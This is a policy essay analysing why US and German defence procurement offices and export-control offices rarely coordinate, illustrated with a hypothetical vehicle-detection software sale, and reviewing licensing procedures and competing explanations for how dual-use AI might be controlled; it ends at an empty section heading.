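# Why defence procurement and non-proliferation offices rarely coordinate, and what that means for controlling dual-use AI

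## How governments buy defence technology and how they control its spread

Defence procurement is how governments buy goods, services and research for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Non-proliferation policy aims to stop or slow the spread of weapons, and of technology useful for making them, to other states and armed groups. Governments do this day to day through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Most large arms-producing states do both, often through separate offices with their own laws, staff and deadlines.

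The separation between buying and controlling offices matters most for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, because its maker can sell to almost anyone unless a rule forbids it. Artificial intelligence is the pressing case because private firms develop most of it and armed forces buy it from them. One view is that these offices connect mainly after a crisis, meaning a breach, scandal, attack or open dispute that forces officials to act on a problem they had left alone. Whether that is right depends partly on what routine contact the offices have. The United States is a good place to look first because it publishes its procedures in unusual detail.

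To illustrate the procedures, suppose a company of sixty people sells software that finds and labels vehicles in aerial photographs. Insurers use it to count cars in flooded car parks, and the US Army wants to use it to find trucks under trees.

### Buying the software

The buyer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025. In its budget, "procurement" means only the money for capital assets such as F-35 fighters and submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Here the word has its broader meaning of obtaining goods and services of any kind. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) lists six phases that a military purchase typically goes through: assessing the need, specifying technical requirements, exploring suppliers and inviting bids, evaluating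 offers and choosing one, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result.

For the photograph software, the need starts with a unit whose analysts cannot get through their drone footage. The Pentagon recently changed how it turns such a complaint into a formal requirement. In August 2025 its leaders ordered an end to JCIDS, the 22-year-old joint system for setting requirements, and returned the job to the individual services, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reported. A council of the services' vice chiefs now ranks the main operational problems facing the joint force, and a new board recommends money for promising solutions. In *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, Deputy Secretary Feinberg set one test for every part of the department, which covers whether it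 is speeding up the delivery of capabilities that solve pressing problems but not who else might obtain them.

The next step is the contract. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees early science and prototypes, including the work of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment sets buying policy. Programme offices inside the services do the buying, and they now answer to "portfolio acquisition executives", each in charge of a family of similar products. The U.S. Air Force (2026) gave its acquisition heads that title in July. Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (November 2025), software buyers start by default with a "commercial solutions opening", in which the office advertises a problem and companies offer what they have. The award is then usually an "other transaction", an agreement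 exempt from most ordinary federal purchasing rules. The Army office posts its problem, the company sends a short pitch and gives a demonstration, and the two sign an agreement for a trial.

Army testers run the software on Army pictures, which include snow, smoke and camouflage that were absent from the insurers' pictures. If it works well enough, units in the field receive it and the company continues to update it. Goussac and Boulanin note that the six phases often overlap and repeat for software. Large hardware takes much longer. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office, puts the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability at over twelve years.

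### From requirements pull to technology push

The F-35 is an example of the older way of buying, called requirements pull, in which the military states a need and pays for technology to meet it. According to Goussac and Boulanin, planners conceived the F-35 in the mid-1990s and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. The photograph software is an example of technology push, in which a firm develops a product for the market and the military then buys it.

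US defence procurement still relies partly on pull, where the government sets requirements and industry builds to them. The Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon programmes, and GAO still lists overly prescriptive requirements among the causes of delay. But policy now leans towards push, where the government buys what industry has already developed. The Pentagon wants its procurement officials to buy as much as they can from the commercial market, and to favour equipment that arrives sooner even if it misses some requirements. It argues that the number of prime contractors has fallen from 51 after the Cold War to five, and that commercial industry is moving ahead of them in several fields.

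The shift changes how much control a government can gain through a purchase. A government that pays for a technology from the start can keep it secret, own the designs, or write limits on resale into the contract before the product exists. But by the time the Army finds the photograph software, the company may already have customers in nine countries. In *Innovation and Its Discontents*, a study of the United States and Germany, Nelson (2020) argues that how a military procures a technology affects the state's later ability to control it, and that people who think about innovation tend not to think about its spread. The second claim is a judgement about how people think, drawn from two countries, and the licensing procedures offer a firmer check on it.

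### Selling the same software abroad

Now a port authority in Southeast Asia wants the software to count trucks at its gates. The company must first find out which department's rules apply. The State Department licenses arms and military services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use goods and some less sensitive military items. A company in doubt can ask State to decide; BIS gave advice on 191 such requests in the year to September 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. Commerce could end up licensing the truck counter while State licenses a version of the same program retrained to recognise missile launchers.

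The company then classifies its product by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and the reasons for control. A product that falls under the Commerce rules but matches no entry is labelled EAR99, and usually needs no licence unless the destination, the buyer or the intended use is a problem. For example, the buyer may be on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence, which BIS usually refuses. Companies may classify their own products or ask BIS for a ruling. The regulation gives BIS 14 days to answer, but by its own figures it took an average of 201 days in fiscal 2023.

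Much of the US control list for dual-use items is negotiated internationally. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced the Western bloc's Cold War embargo committee in 1996, has 42 member states, which agree on common lists of conventional arms and of dual-use goods, software and technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the agreed items into American rules, as it does for three other groups that cover chemical and biological, missile, and nuclear technology. Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block a new entry. Each government applies the lists under its own law and decides for itself which sales to allow. The arrangement does not cover what members' armed forces buy.

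If the software does need a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Part 750* of the export rules gives BIS nine days after registering the application to check the classification and then approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, return it because no licence is needed, or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain kinds. Defense is mainly concerned with items listed for national security or regional stability reasons, and with encryption. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or refusal, and is treated as having no objection if it does not respond. To recommend refusal, it must cite a basis in both statute and regulation.

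If the departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, an interagency body at Commerce, considers their recommendations and decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within 11 days. The losing side then has five days to appeal to a board under the Commerce Secretary, which also has 11 days to decide. After that, there are five days to appeal to the President. Together with the first nine and thirty days, these steps add up to the overall limit of 90 days, which excludes time spent on such things as a check on the foreign buyer. The procedure goes back to President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), an executive order. In a message to Congress, the White House gave the order's two principles as the 90-day limit and the right of the other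 departments to review any application.

Few applications are escalated. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that in fiscal 2023 it processed 37,943 applications, approving 85 per cent, refusing 2 per cent and returning the rest without action. The Operating Committee considered 614 cases, and the next level considered 45. Applications took an average of 38 days. By 2025 the average had risen to 62 days, with about 30,500 applications, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that 56 per cent of respondents put their average wait above 180 days. However, only 31 people gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and companies with a grievance had the most reason to reply.

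If the foreign customer prefers to buy a stake in the company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews the investment for security risks. The Treasury chairs the committee, and Defense and Commerce are among its members. CFIUS can clear a deal, attach conditions, or recommend that the President block it. According to MLex's *CFIUS annual report says it cleared two-thirds of covered transactions*, CFIUS cleared that share within 30 days in 2025.

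### Where the two systems meet

Procurement and non-proliferation officials exchange plenty of documents. For the crisis question, though, coordination means that one side's decision changes, by rule or routine, because of what the other side knows or needs. Copied memos and phone calls between friends do not count as coordination.

By that test, the Pentagon's review of export licences is coordination. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) is responsible for it, and its *Export Control Directorate* page describes a single entry and exit point for the Pentagon's reviews of both State and Commerce licences. If the port authority's application reaches DTSA and its reviewers object in time, with legal grounds, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot simply approve the sale, and the case goes to the Operating Committee.

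The rule gives Defense a say in licensing, but in practice it has less influence when BIS holds the information. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee. The officials found out by accident while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS acknowledged five of the seven and argued that the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not fit the transaction. It also told the auditors that it had agreed in 2023 to take such cases to the other departments instead of deleting the conditions. Reviewers also said they had sometimes recommended refusal just to start a dispute, because a dispute got them information about the buyer that BIS had not given them.

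Licence review is one of several standing links.

| Link | What sets it off | What Defense can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Licence review | A company applies to export | Whether the licence issues, and on what conditions |
| Jurisdiction request | A company asks which department's rules apply | State's decision, through advice |
| CFIUS | A foreign investor seeks a stake in a US company | Clearance, conditions or a recommendation to block |
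| Entity List committee | A department proposes a foreign organisation | Who goes on the list and who comes off |
| Emerging-technology process, under a 2018 law | Officials judge that a new technology may need control | What the control list covers |

Defense has a say even when no company wants to export, because the Entity List committee and the emerging-technology process need no application. GAO records that Defense is a core member of the BIS steering committee on emerging technology, and that committee can propose a control before anyone has tried to ship anything. But none of the five processes starts when the armed forces decide to buy something.

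When the Army signs for the photograph software, none of these procedures requires anyone to send the contract to BIS or ask DTSA what would follow if a rival's army got the same program. A standard clause requires the company to obey export law, which already applied to it. Big weapon programmes write plans to protect their critical technology from theft and reverse engineering, but such a plan can protect little in software already on sale to insurers. If the program is EAR99 and the port authority is a harmless customer, the company won't apply for a licence and DTSA may never hear of the sale. If the company does apply, the product is already finished and the customer is waiting. The reviewers can approve, refuse or add conditions, but they cannot reopen the Army's contract to pay for a weaker export version or to buy exclusive rights to the military one.

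Licence reviewers are not guaranteed to receive information about purchases either. The Defense Technology Security Administration's *Defense Technology Security Reviews*, an archived page from 2016, lists the main factors in a licence review: the technology, the details of the deal, whether the product suits the stated use, the good faith of the end user, and any risk to national security. The last factor could include harm to American units that depend on the same product, but nothing on the list requires reviewers to find out whether any units do.

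The Pentagon has only recently linked technology security to buying. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) moved from the Pentagon's policy chief to its acquisition chief, in the Department of War's *Unifying the Department's Arms Transfer and Security Cooperation Enterprise to Improve Efficiency* (2025). The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2026), which handles arms sales to allies and moved at the same time, announced on 10 February that the transfer was complete and would bring technology security into purchases earlier. Hegseth's memo also mentions policy revisions to require "exportability", or features that make a weapon suitable for sale abroad, in designs from the outset. If this works as described, officials who know about the spread of technology will influence what the Pentagon buys while there is still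 time to change it.

Trade, not a breach or scandal, prompted the move, which counts against the idea that only a crisis produces links between the offices. But Hegseth cited more than 16,000 open government-to-government sales cases worth $903 billion and wanted the total to grow, so the new chain of command could as easily soften DTSA's reviews as bring its advice forward. The Department of War memo also left for later study where to place any DTSA duties unrelated to arms sales, which would seem to include reviewing Commerce's dual-use licences. Early advice on design helps only where the Pentagon helps with the design, and the company had finished its photograph software before the Army saw it.

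## Why the buying and controlling offices have little reason to coordinate

The Army's buyer can call the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), the Pentagon office that reviews export licences, before signing for the photograph software, but has little reason to. Competing explanations for this focus on what earns each office credit, what the law lets it do, what its staff know, when it acts, and who bears the consequences if a technology spreads. All of these could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about when the two sides will coordinate.

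### Speed on one side, denial on the other

Buyers earn credit mainly for speed, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) calls the guiding principle of the reformed buying system. Even reviews must now be justified by how they speed delivery, according to Miller Canfield's *Department of War Launches Sweeping Realignment of Acquisition and Foreign Military Sales*. A check on where the photograph software might end up would be hard to justify, because it adds a step now and any benefit comes years later.

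Licence reviewers have a different job. DTSA's *Who We Are* page says the agency's mission is to identify and reduce the security risks of sending controlled information and advanced technology abroad. A reviewer who delays a harmless sale mostly annoys the exporter, which is a much smaller failure than letting a sensitive sensor reach a hostile army. The agency also aims to improve foreign partners' capabilities, so the contrast with the buying offices is not total.

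Some evidence suggests that departments' missions shape export decisions. *Beyond Economics and Security* (Pryor, 2016), a dissertation on how advanced countries apply export controls, builds on a 1999 study by Jones of American sales to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Jones found that the Defense Department repeatedly warned that Iraq's military would probably use the advanced dual-use products on order. Commerce, with State's support, repeatedly challenged the warnings. Each department's position followed from its mission and hardly changed over time.

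But that dispute was between Defense and Commerce, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon's buyers disagreed with its own licence reviewers. Some of Pryor's interviewees thought Defense was coming to value exports as a way to support its suppliers. A government researcher also told her that the National Security Agency would prefer American commercial encryption to be exported, as long as the agency had the keys.

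### Pryor's comparison of three countries

Pryor also tested whether missions explain differences between countries. If they do, a country that gives its defence ministry more say over licences should send fewer sensitive goods to a potential adversary. She compared exports to China from the United States, Britain and Japan, mostly between 1998 and 2014. All three belong to the same international control groups and have capable licensing offices. She scored the defence ministry's role as low in Japan, medium in Britain and high in the United States.

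Governments publish little about dual-use licences, so Pryor worked from customs records. She picked eight customs codes for goods that were likely to need a licence more than half the time. They fell into five groups: encryption, navigation, thermal imaging, chemicals and telescopic rifle sights. She then compared the value of exports with six possible influences:

- how threatening China seemed to the exporting country
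- how dangerous the technology was
- how much the country depended on trade
- how much the industry mattered to the economy
- how large a role the defence ministry had
- whether the technology raised a concern, such as human rights, that a ministry with a say in licensing was responsible for

The United States and Japan sent China less of the equipment with the most direct military use, while Britain, which did not see China as a direct military threat, sent relatively more. Neither trade dependence nor the size of the industry had the expected effect on exports. Evidence that ministries' particular concerns affected exports was mixed, since Britain held back technologies that posed human rights risks but the United States did not, although its State Department takes part in licensing.

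Pryor found no evidence that a larger role for the defence ministry reduced exports. Japan, where the ministry had the smallest role, held back militarily useful goods much as the United States did. But this is a weak test. Each country's score for the ministry's role stayed the same throughout, so Pryor could not separate the effect of that role from other differences between Japan and the United States. She had fewer than 500 observations, relied on descriptive charts, and used customs codes that also cover goods needing no licence. She also scored each ministry as a whole, so a ministry whose buyers never spoke to its licence reviewers could still score high.

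### Separate laws and separate knowledge

Different statutes govern American export controls and defence buying. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 covers weapons exports. Dual-use exports came under a 1979 act that lapsed for the last time in 2001. Presidents then used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until Congress passed a new law in 2018. In Congress, the armed services committees write the law on defence buying, while the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees oversee dual-use controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its money through Commerce's budget. A Pentagon buyer who wanted to pay for a safer export version of a commercial product would need legal authority and money for a problem that Congress has assigned to another department.

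*Fostering Interagency Collaboration for Upstream Counterproliferation* (Rautio, 2017) lists budgets, authorities, jurisdictions and personalities among the obstacles that too often frustrate common policy in the US security bureaucracy. This is a practitioner's judgement about efforts to stop weapons of mass destruction, and it does not show how much each obstacle matters. The work of the congressional committees also overlaps to some extent. Congress passed the 2018 export control law as part of that year's defence authorisation act, which also sets rules for Pentagon buying.

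Even if the law allowed more joint work, the offices would still hold different information. Buyers limit knowledge of classified programmes to people who need it, and licensing offices guard what exporters tell them. Their records can also be hard to match. Pryor found that one export control category, for information security equipment, corresponded to 74 ten-digit customs codes, and that a single customs code could fall under several control categories. Matching these records to the Army's list of software trials would be harder still, because licensing and customs officials at least both deal with exports.

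Expertise divides officials too. Nelson claims that people who think about innovation tend not to think about spread. Bajema (2019), in *Countering WMD in the Digital Age*, describes another division, in which the US government separates cyber threats from weapons of mass destruction and biotechnology from biological weapons. The technology no longer fits those categories well. For example, Canadian scientists rebuilt the horsepox virus in six months, for about $100,000, from DNA they had ordered by post. Bajema's examples concern specialists in different threats, so they support the general point about expertise more than any claim about buyers.

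Britain has removed some of these barriers. Its licensing system lets every department involved in a review see and comment on an application, and Pryor got the impression from her interviews that the process was generally collaborative. But the system starts with an export application, so British buyers get no earlier warning than American ones.

### Early decisions and other people's costs

Timing could keep the offices from coordinating even if they had the same goals and information. The planners of a fighter aircraft may have moved on years before anyone has to decide on a particular foreign sale. Hegseth's plan to require exportability in new designs would raise the question of foreign sales earlier, and in the memo describing the plan, the Department of War promises more money for export features. The department also plans to combine data on purchases, industrial capacity, technology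 protection and foreign sales, but its stated purpose is to compare foreign demand with what factories can produce. Officials could use the same data to look for proliferation risks, but the memo contains no instruction to do so.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to act but hard to know what harm to prevent. Later, the harm is clearer but prevention is more difficult. With a fighter aircraft, the buyer decides early and the licensing officer decides late. With commercial software, foreign sales may come first, so the order can reverse. Timing therefore explains the lack of coordination better for weapons than for commercial AI.

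The harm from spread also falls on someone other than the buyer. Economists call such a harm an externality, and Pryor uses the term for the security risk that comes with dual-use exports. Suppose a rival army gets the photograph software and uses it to find American trucks. The office that bought the software for the US Army has still met its schedule and budget, and a different office has to pay for better camouflage, perhaps ten years later.

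Exports can even help the buying office. *Trump Administration Seeks to Establish America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, a legal summary of a 2026 executive order, reports that the order uses arms sales to support Pentagon buying by strengthening supply chains and avoiding backlogs of priority parts. The order also gives the Pentagon's acquisition chief a seat on a task force to promote sales. These incentives apply to senior officials who deal in arms. A junior buyer of commercial software may gain nothing from exports but still have no reason to worry about them.

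### The trade-off between competence and control

Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a state relying on private AI experts cannot maximise both their competence and its control over them. Strict control makes the experts less useful because it limits the independence and speed that made them worth hiring. Leaving them alone risks what the theory calls "slippage", when firms develop or use technology in ways the state does not want, including by letting it reach rivals. The theory does not depend on the habits of particular offices.

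A state's choice between private expertise and control depends on two pressures. Fast technological change makes expertise more valuable, and strong competition with other states makes control more urgent. The theory predicts a different form of control for each combination of these pressures. Johansen and Kruck tested it on American policy towards autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They compared US with Chinese military spending, tracked AI patents and computing power, and searched official documents for signs that the pressures had influenced policy. They said in advance that they would consider the theory false if the pressures and the forms of control did not change together.

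| Period | Technological change | Rivalry with China | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Joint research by the state and private experts |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Light rules and self-regulation by firms |
| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Building expertise inside government |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Binding rules for firms the state relies on |

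Johansen and Kruck found the predicted pattern. US defence spending was about thirteen times China's in the 1990s, seven times in 2010 and 3.7 times in 2015. As the gap narrowed, the Pentagon put more money into its own research and in 2018 set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Each approach also left officials dissatisfied. During the period of light regulation, for example, the Army cancelled Future Combat Systems, a programme of networked vehicles that had been difficult to oversee because the Army worked with Boeing almost as a partner. Johansen and Kruck argue that party politics explains the record less well, because light regulation continued from George W. Bush's presidency into Barack Obama's first term.

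The evidence is suggestive, but each of the four predictions rests on one period in one country, and the ratings are open to dispute. Johansen and Kruck rate technological change in the mid to late 2010s as moderate, partly because patenting levelled off. They rate the early 2020s as strong, partly because the computing power used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. But OpenAI had published the same doubling time in 2018, for the years since 2012. If change was already fast in the late 2010s, then under the theory binding rules should have come several years earlier than they did.

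The theory matters for the crisis question because, under it, policy can change without a scandal. As rivalry grows and technology advances faster, officials tire of the current approach and try another. In the early 2020s, the US government restricted exports of AI chips to China, while the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, drew up a list of vetted drones. Both decisions tightened control, but they count as coordination only if one changed the other. The theory can't show whether that happened, because it treats the state as a single actor.

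### Why a crisis might join the two sides

Punctuated equilibrium theory, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in 1993, gives a reason to expect links between the buying and controlling offices after a crisis. Leaders can attend to only a few problems at once. They leave the rest to specialists in agencies, legislatures and industry, who make small adjustments, so policy can stay much the same for decades. When an event draws leaders' attention, new people get involved and policy can change a great deal quickly. Then a new arrangement becomes established and leaders turn to other problems.

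Defence buying and export licensing both fit the part of this description that covers quiet periods. Neither the Army's buyer nor the licensing officer can overrule the other, and the people with authority over both rarely look at individual sales. But if newspapers reported that a hostile army was using the photograph software, the White House would have to answer for both the purchase and the export on the same day.

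The history of export controls suggests that a crisis can produce new rules without making the buying and controlling offices coordinate. Pryor recounts that governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's nuclear test and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the exposure of A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, the UN Security Council required all states to have effective export controls. These measures strengthened the controlling side, but none made armed forces consider proliferation when buying equipment.

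Large changes can also happen without a crisis. Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", citing the world wars that preceded the League of Nations and the United Nations. But he also cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a case of swift action, and climate change as a case where action has been difficult despite broad scientific agreement about the danger. A new leader can have a similar effect to a shock. President Kennedy sharply increased civil defence spending soon after taking office, at a time of rising Cold War tension but without a war.

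Punctuated equilibrium theory is also better at describing sudden change than at predicting its date or direction. Researchers can easily find an alarming event before almost any reform and call it the cause. For a fair test, they have to decide in advance what counts as a crisis, then check whether officials had started work on linking the two offices before the crisis happened.

### The case for keeping the offices apart

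Some officials have argued that the separation is useful. In 1998 the Pentagon planned to fold DTSA into a new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose director would report to the under secretary for acquisition. Peter Leitner, who reviewed export licences at DTSA, testified to Congress against the plan. Government Executive's *DoD reorganization sparks fight* (1998) reports that he considered the new chain of command a crucial problem and said the change would "put a stake through the heart" of what remained of export control.

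Such objections reflect concern about a conflict of interest. An acquisition chief needs financially healthy suppliers, and foreign sales help keep them in business. If the same person also oversees the review of those sales, the Pentagon is judging exports that help its own programmes. Congress acted on a similar concern in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

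The Pentagon went ahead with the merger. According to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Threat Reduction Agency Created* (1998), the merger followed a 1997 reform programme and combined DTSA with agencies for special weapons and on-site inspection. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency notes that its director also headed DTSA for a time before the two separated again. By 2025 DTSA was back under the policy chief, where it had started in 1985, and Hegseth then moved it again. Neither the 1998 merger nor Hegseth's move followed a breach or a scandal.

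The latest move makes the conflict of interest more pressing. When the Defense Security Cooperation Agency announced that the transfer was complete, acquisition chief Michael Duffey praised the President's plan for "aggressive promotion of U.S. defense sales". The law firm Miller & Chevalier sees the reorganisation as treating arms exports as "a lever of industrial strategy". Hegseth's memo keeps a check in place by leaving the policy chief responsible for the strategic direction of arms transfers. The conflict of interest is a reason to keep buyers from approving exports, but it does not justify keeping buyers and reviewers ignorant of each other's work.

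### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about when a link should appear and what would count as evidence against them.

| Explanation | When a link should appear | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different missions | Leaders start judging buyers partly on spread | Buyers act on spread although leaders still judge them only on speed and performance |
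| Separate laws, budgets and committees | A law or shared budget gives one side power over the other's decisions | The sides coordinate for years without either |
| Secrecy and different expertise | Staff gain access to each other's records and specialists | Access improves and decisions stay the same |
| Timing | Buyers pay for a technology early enough to change its design | Buyers and controllers act at the same time and still do not coordinate |
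| Costs that fall on others | Spread starts to cost the buying programme money, time or a supplier | Buyers limit spread at their own expense |
| Competence and control | Technology and rivalry both intensify, with or without a scandal | Control tightens while neither pressure changes |
| Crisis | An event forces leaders with authority over both sides to step in | Officials build a working link before any such event |
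| Conflict of interest | Links can form at any time, but joint offices go easier on their own suppliers | Joint offices refuse those suppliers as often as separate ones do |

One event can fit several rows. A scandal may lead Congress to pass a law, which may then change how leaders judge buyers. The order of events and what happens afterwards help to separate these explanations. If officials drafted the link between the offices before the scandal, the crisis may have only sped it up. If the link fades once leaders lose interest, their attention was probably sustaining it. A link that lasts because a statute requires it, or because buyers are now worse off when technology spreads, points to the law or to buyers' incentives.

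## The United States and Germany compared on AI and 3D printing

Most of Amy Nelson's 2020 study of the United States and Germany is about whether the way a country develops and adopts military technology affects its ability to stop that technology from spreading. The view that procurement and non-proliferation offices connect only after a crisis appears in one sentence near the end.

### How Nelson compared the two countries

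Nelson treated each country's "national model" of innovation as a combination of research spending and procurement. She used "procurement" to mean the armed forces' adoption of new technology, and explicitly excluded the bureaucratic process of buying it. Most of her evidence therefore concerns what governments fund and what soldiers use, and she says little about whether contracting officers talk to licensing officers.

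She picked the United States and Germany, which were close to opposites. The American defence industry is far larger than any other. After the Second World War, Germany put its engineering skill into exports and kept civilian and military research apart. She studied AI and 3D printing, which builds objects in thin layers from a digital file. She chose these technologies because they could change warfare and add to proliferation, because both governments were investing heavily in them, and because enough public information existed. Her sources are mostly government strategies, press reports, industry studies and earlier scholarship.

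Nelson's "duration-to-export" is the time between an invention's completion and its first export, legal or illegal. Officials can use this time to work out whether a technology is dangerous and what to do about it. Nelson argues, without giving figures, that this time is getting shorter because several countries now develop the same technologies at once and most of these technologies also have civilian uses.

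### Why off-the-shelf products are hard to keep from others

Nelson's link between buying and control is clearest in commercial off-the-shelf products, the usual result of technology push. A military that buys one gets expert work quickly and cheaply but gives up control over the finished product and over who else can have it. She adds that such products often cost more in the long run because they go out of date sooner.

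Technology that an army can acquire quickly can also spread to its rivals, as the photograph software shows. The Army can have it within months because insurers have already paid for its development. For the same reason, a rival army may be able to buy the insurers' version or steal a copy from one of the company's customers. Nelson expects this to produce a cycle in which one military gains a brief advantage, others catch up, and the first has to buy again.

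This account is plausible, but Nelson offers no data on how much faster off-the-shelf products spread or how much more they eventually cost. Commercial products also differ in how easily a firm can withdraw them. A firm can cut off a customer if its software runs only on its own servers, but it cannot easily get back copies it has shipped.

Nelson presents the move to off-the-shelf buying as an American development, but her description of Germany includes it too. The German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, had a purchasing directive that favoured products already on the market and called for proof that a supplier could make them. So the two countries differed more in how much new technology their armed forces wanted than in how they bought it.

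### What she found in each country

The United States aimed its AI spending at the battlefield. Nelson cites an estimate of $1 billion for the Pentagon in 2019 and a $2 billion DARPA programme for 2018 to 2023. Germany's 2018 AI strategy promised €3 billion over seven years, mostly to help industry. Nelson calls the Bundeswehr's own work on AI "relatively nascent and opaque", and the work she could find concerned data analysis for intelligence. Germany had no immediate plans to buy autonomous weapons.

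The pattern was similar in 3D printing. The US Navy was printing parts, and the Army had given the manufacturer 3D Systems a $15 million contract. In Germany, 18 of the 72 Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research with partial state funding, worked on the technology, but few of their results had military uses.

Both governments were slow to control 3D printing. Defense Distributed, a Texas group, put plans for a printable plastic gun online, and the State Department ordered their removal under the arms export rules. In Germany, makers of 3D printing equipment had export compliance programmes, but Nelson wrote that universities and Fraunhofer institutes operated outside the scope of export controls.

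According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), research organisations need export licences just as companies do, although EU rules exempt basic scientific research. The weakness in the system is more in practice than in law. SIPRI researcher Héau (2025) describes continuing difficulties in applying export controls in universities and research institutes.

The sale of Kuka, a German maker of industrial robots, to the Chinese company Midea in 2016 is the nearest thing to a crisis in the study. Nelson reports that Germany sought restrictions on foreign investment in dual-use technology only after the takeover. Under the rules she describes, the economy ministry can review a non-EU investor's purchase of at least 25 per cent of a German company, or 10 per cent in sensitive sectors. It consults other ministries when a case concerns them.

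The Kuka case supports the claim that Germany reacts late. The new rules gave the economy ministry power over investors but did not change Bundeswehr purchasing, so the case does not show that procurement and control offices coordinate.

Nelson also describes a Franco-German agreement that provides evidence to the contrary. In January 2019 the two countries signed the Aachen Treaty, under which they planned a joint tank and a joint fighter aircraft. A later annex tied export rights to each country's share of the work. Either country could veto a sale that harmed its direct interests or national security, unless it had contributed relatively little to the project.

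The annex meets the test for coordination because a decision about joint development set a rule for who could later block an export. The governments also agreed to it before either weapon existed. However, it made German export policy more permissive, since Berlin promised that it would generally not obstruct French sales of joint products. The fighter project collapsed in June 2026, so the rule was never applied to a sale of the aircraft.

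### What Nelson says about crises

In her findings chapter, Nelson observes that governments have good reason to protect technology they have paid for. She argues that they are not organised as if they did, because procurement and non-proliferation sit in different parts of any bureaucracy and generally have little interaction. She cites "recent anecdotal evidence" that in both countries the two connect only after a crisis "or if a security threat forces existential reconciliation". She adds that the processes for preventing proliferation are largely reactive.

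Nelson gives no footnote for her sentence on crises and does not name the incidents behind it. The second half of the sentence makes her claim broader than the view that only a crisis joins the two sides. If officials linked the offices because China looked more threatening, without any breach or scandal, that would fit her sentence but count against the narrower view. She writes only that the two sides "connect", and does not claim that the connection changes decisions or lasts.

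The rest of the chapter offers a reason why governments act late. By the time officials can tell which technologies matter to armed forces, companies depend on open markets for the income that pays for further development, and any rule meets more resistance. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, with a commercial cause added. It has little to do with how governments arrange their offices, so a joint office of buyers and controllers would face the same problem.

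Nelson also cites two DARPA programmes as examples of preventive thinking. Safe Genes was developing genetic "turn-off" switches so that safety would be part of the technology from the start, and Explainable AI was working on systems that could produce explanations for their choices. The programmes show that a Pentagon research agency can plan for harm before it happens, but neither gave licensing officials any influence over what the Pentagon bought.

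### What two countries and an unnamed official can show

The United States and Germany differ in military spending, history, industry and attitudes to risk. If one controls technology better than the other, any of these could be the reason. Nelson herself suggests that German culture, which she considers more accepting of the limits of human judgement, might lead to caution whatever the national model.

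She also reports that the offices are separate in both countries, which makes it less likely that the separation is an American peculiarity. But the finding does not help to show that the method of procurement matters, because the two countries have very different procurement models.

The two technologies she chose, AI and 3D printing, both depend on digital files and come largely from private firms. Because she does not compare them with an older weapon built to military requirements, she cannot separate the effect of buying commercially from the effect of files being easy to copy. She also does not measure how far either technology spread. A companion report by Alexander Montgomery covers that subject.

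The interviews add little on this point. Three footnotes refer to an anonymous German government official. They support a description of Germany as reluctant to seek military advantage and a summary of its principles for arms exports. None supports the sentence about crises, and Nelson cites no American interviews. A reader cannot tell which ministry the official worked for or whether they had ever dealt with procurement.

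Nelson had worked in the State Department office that licenses arms exports, and had held a fellowship in Berlin while studying German military innovation. She may well have known of incidents she could not describe. Her claim is a reasonable hypothesis from someone who knew one side of the system well, but testing it requires documented cases.

### Germany becomes a buyer of military AI

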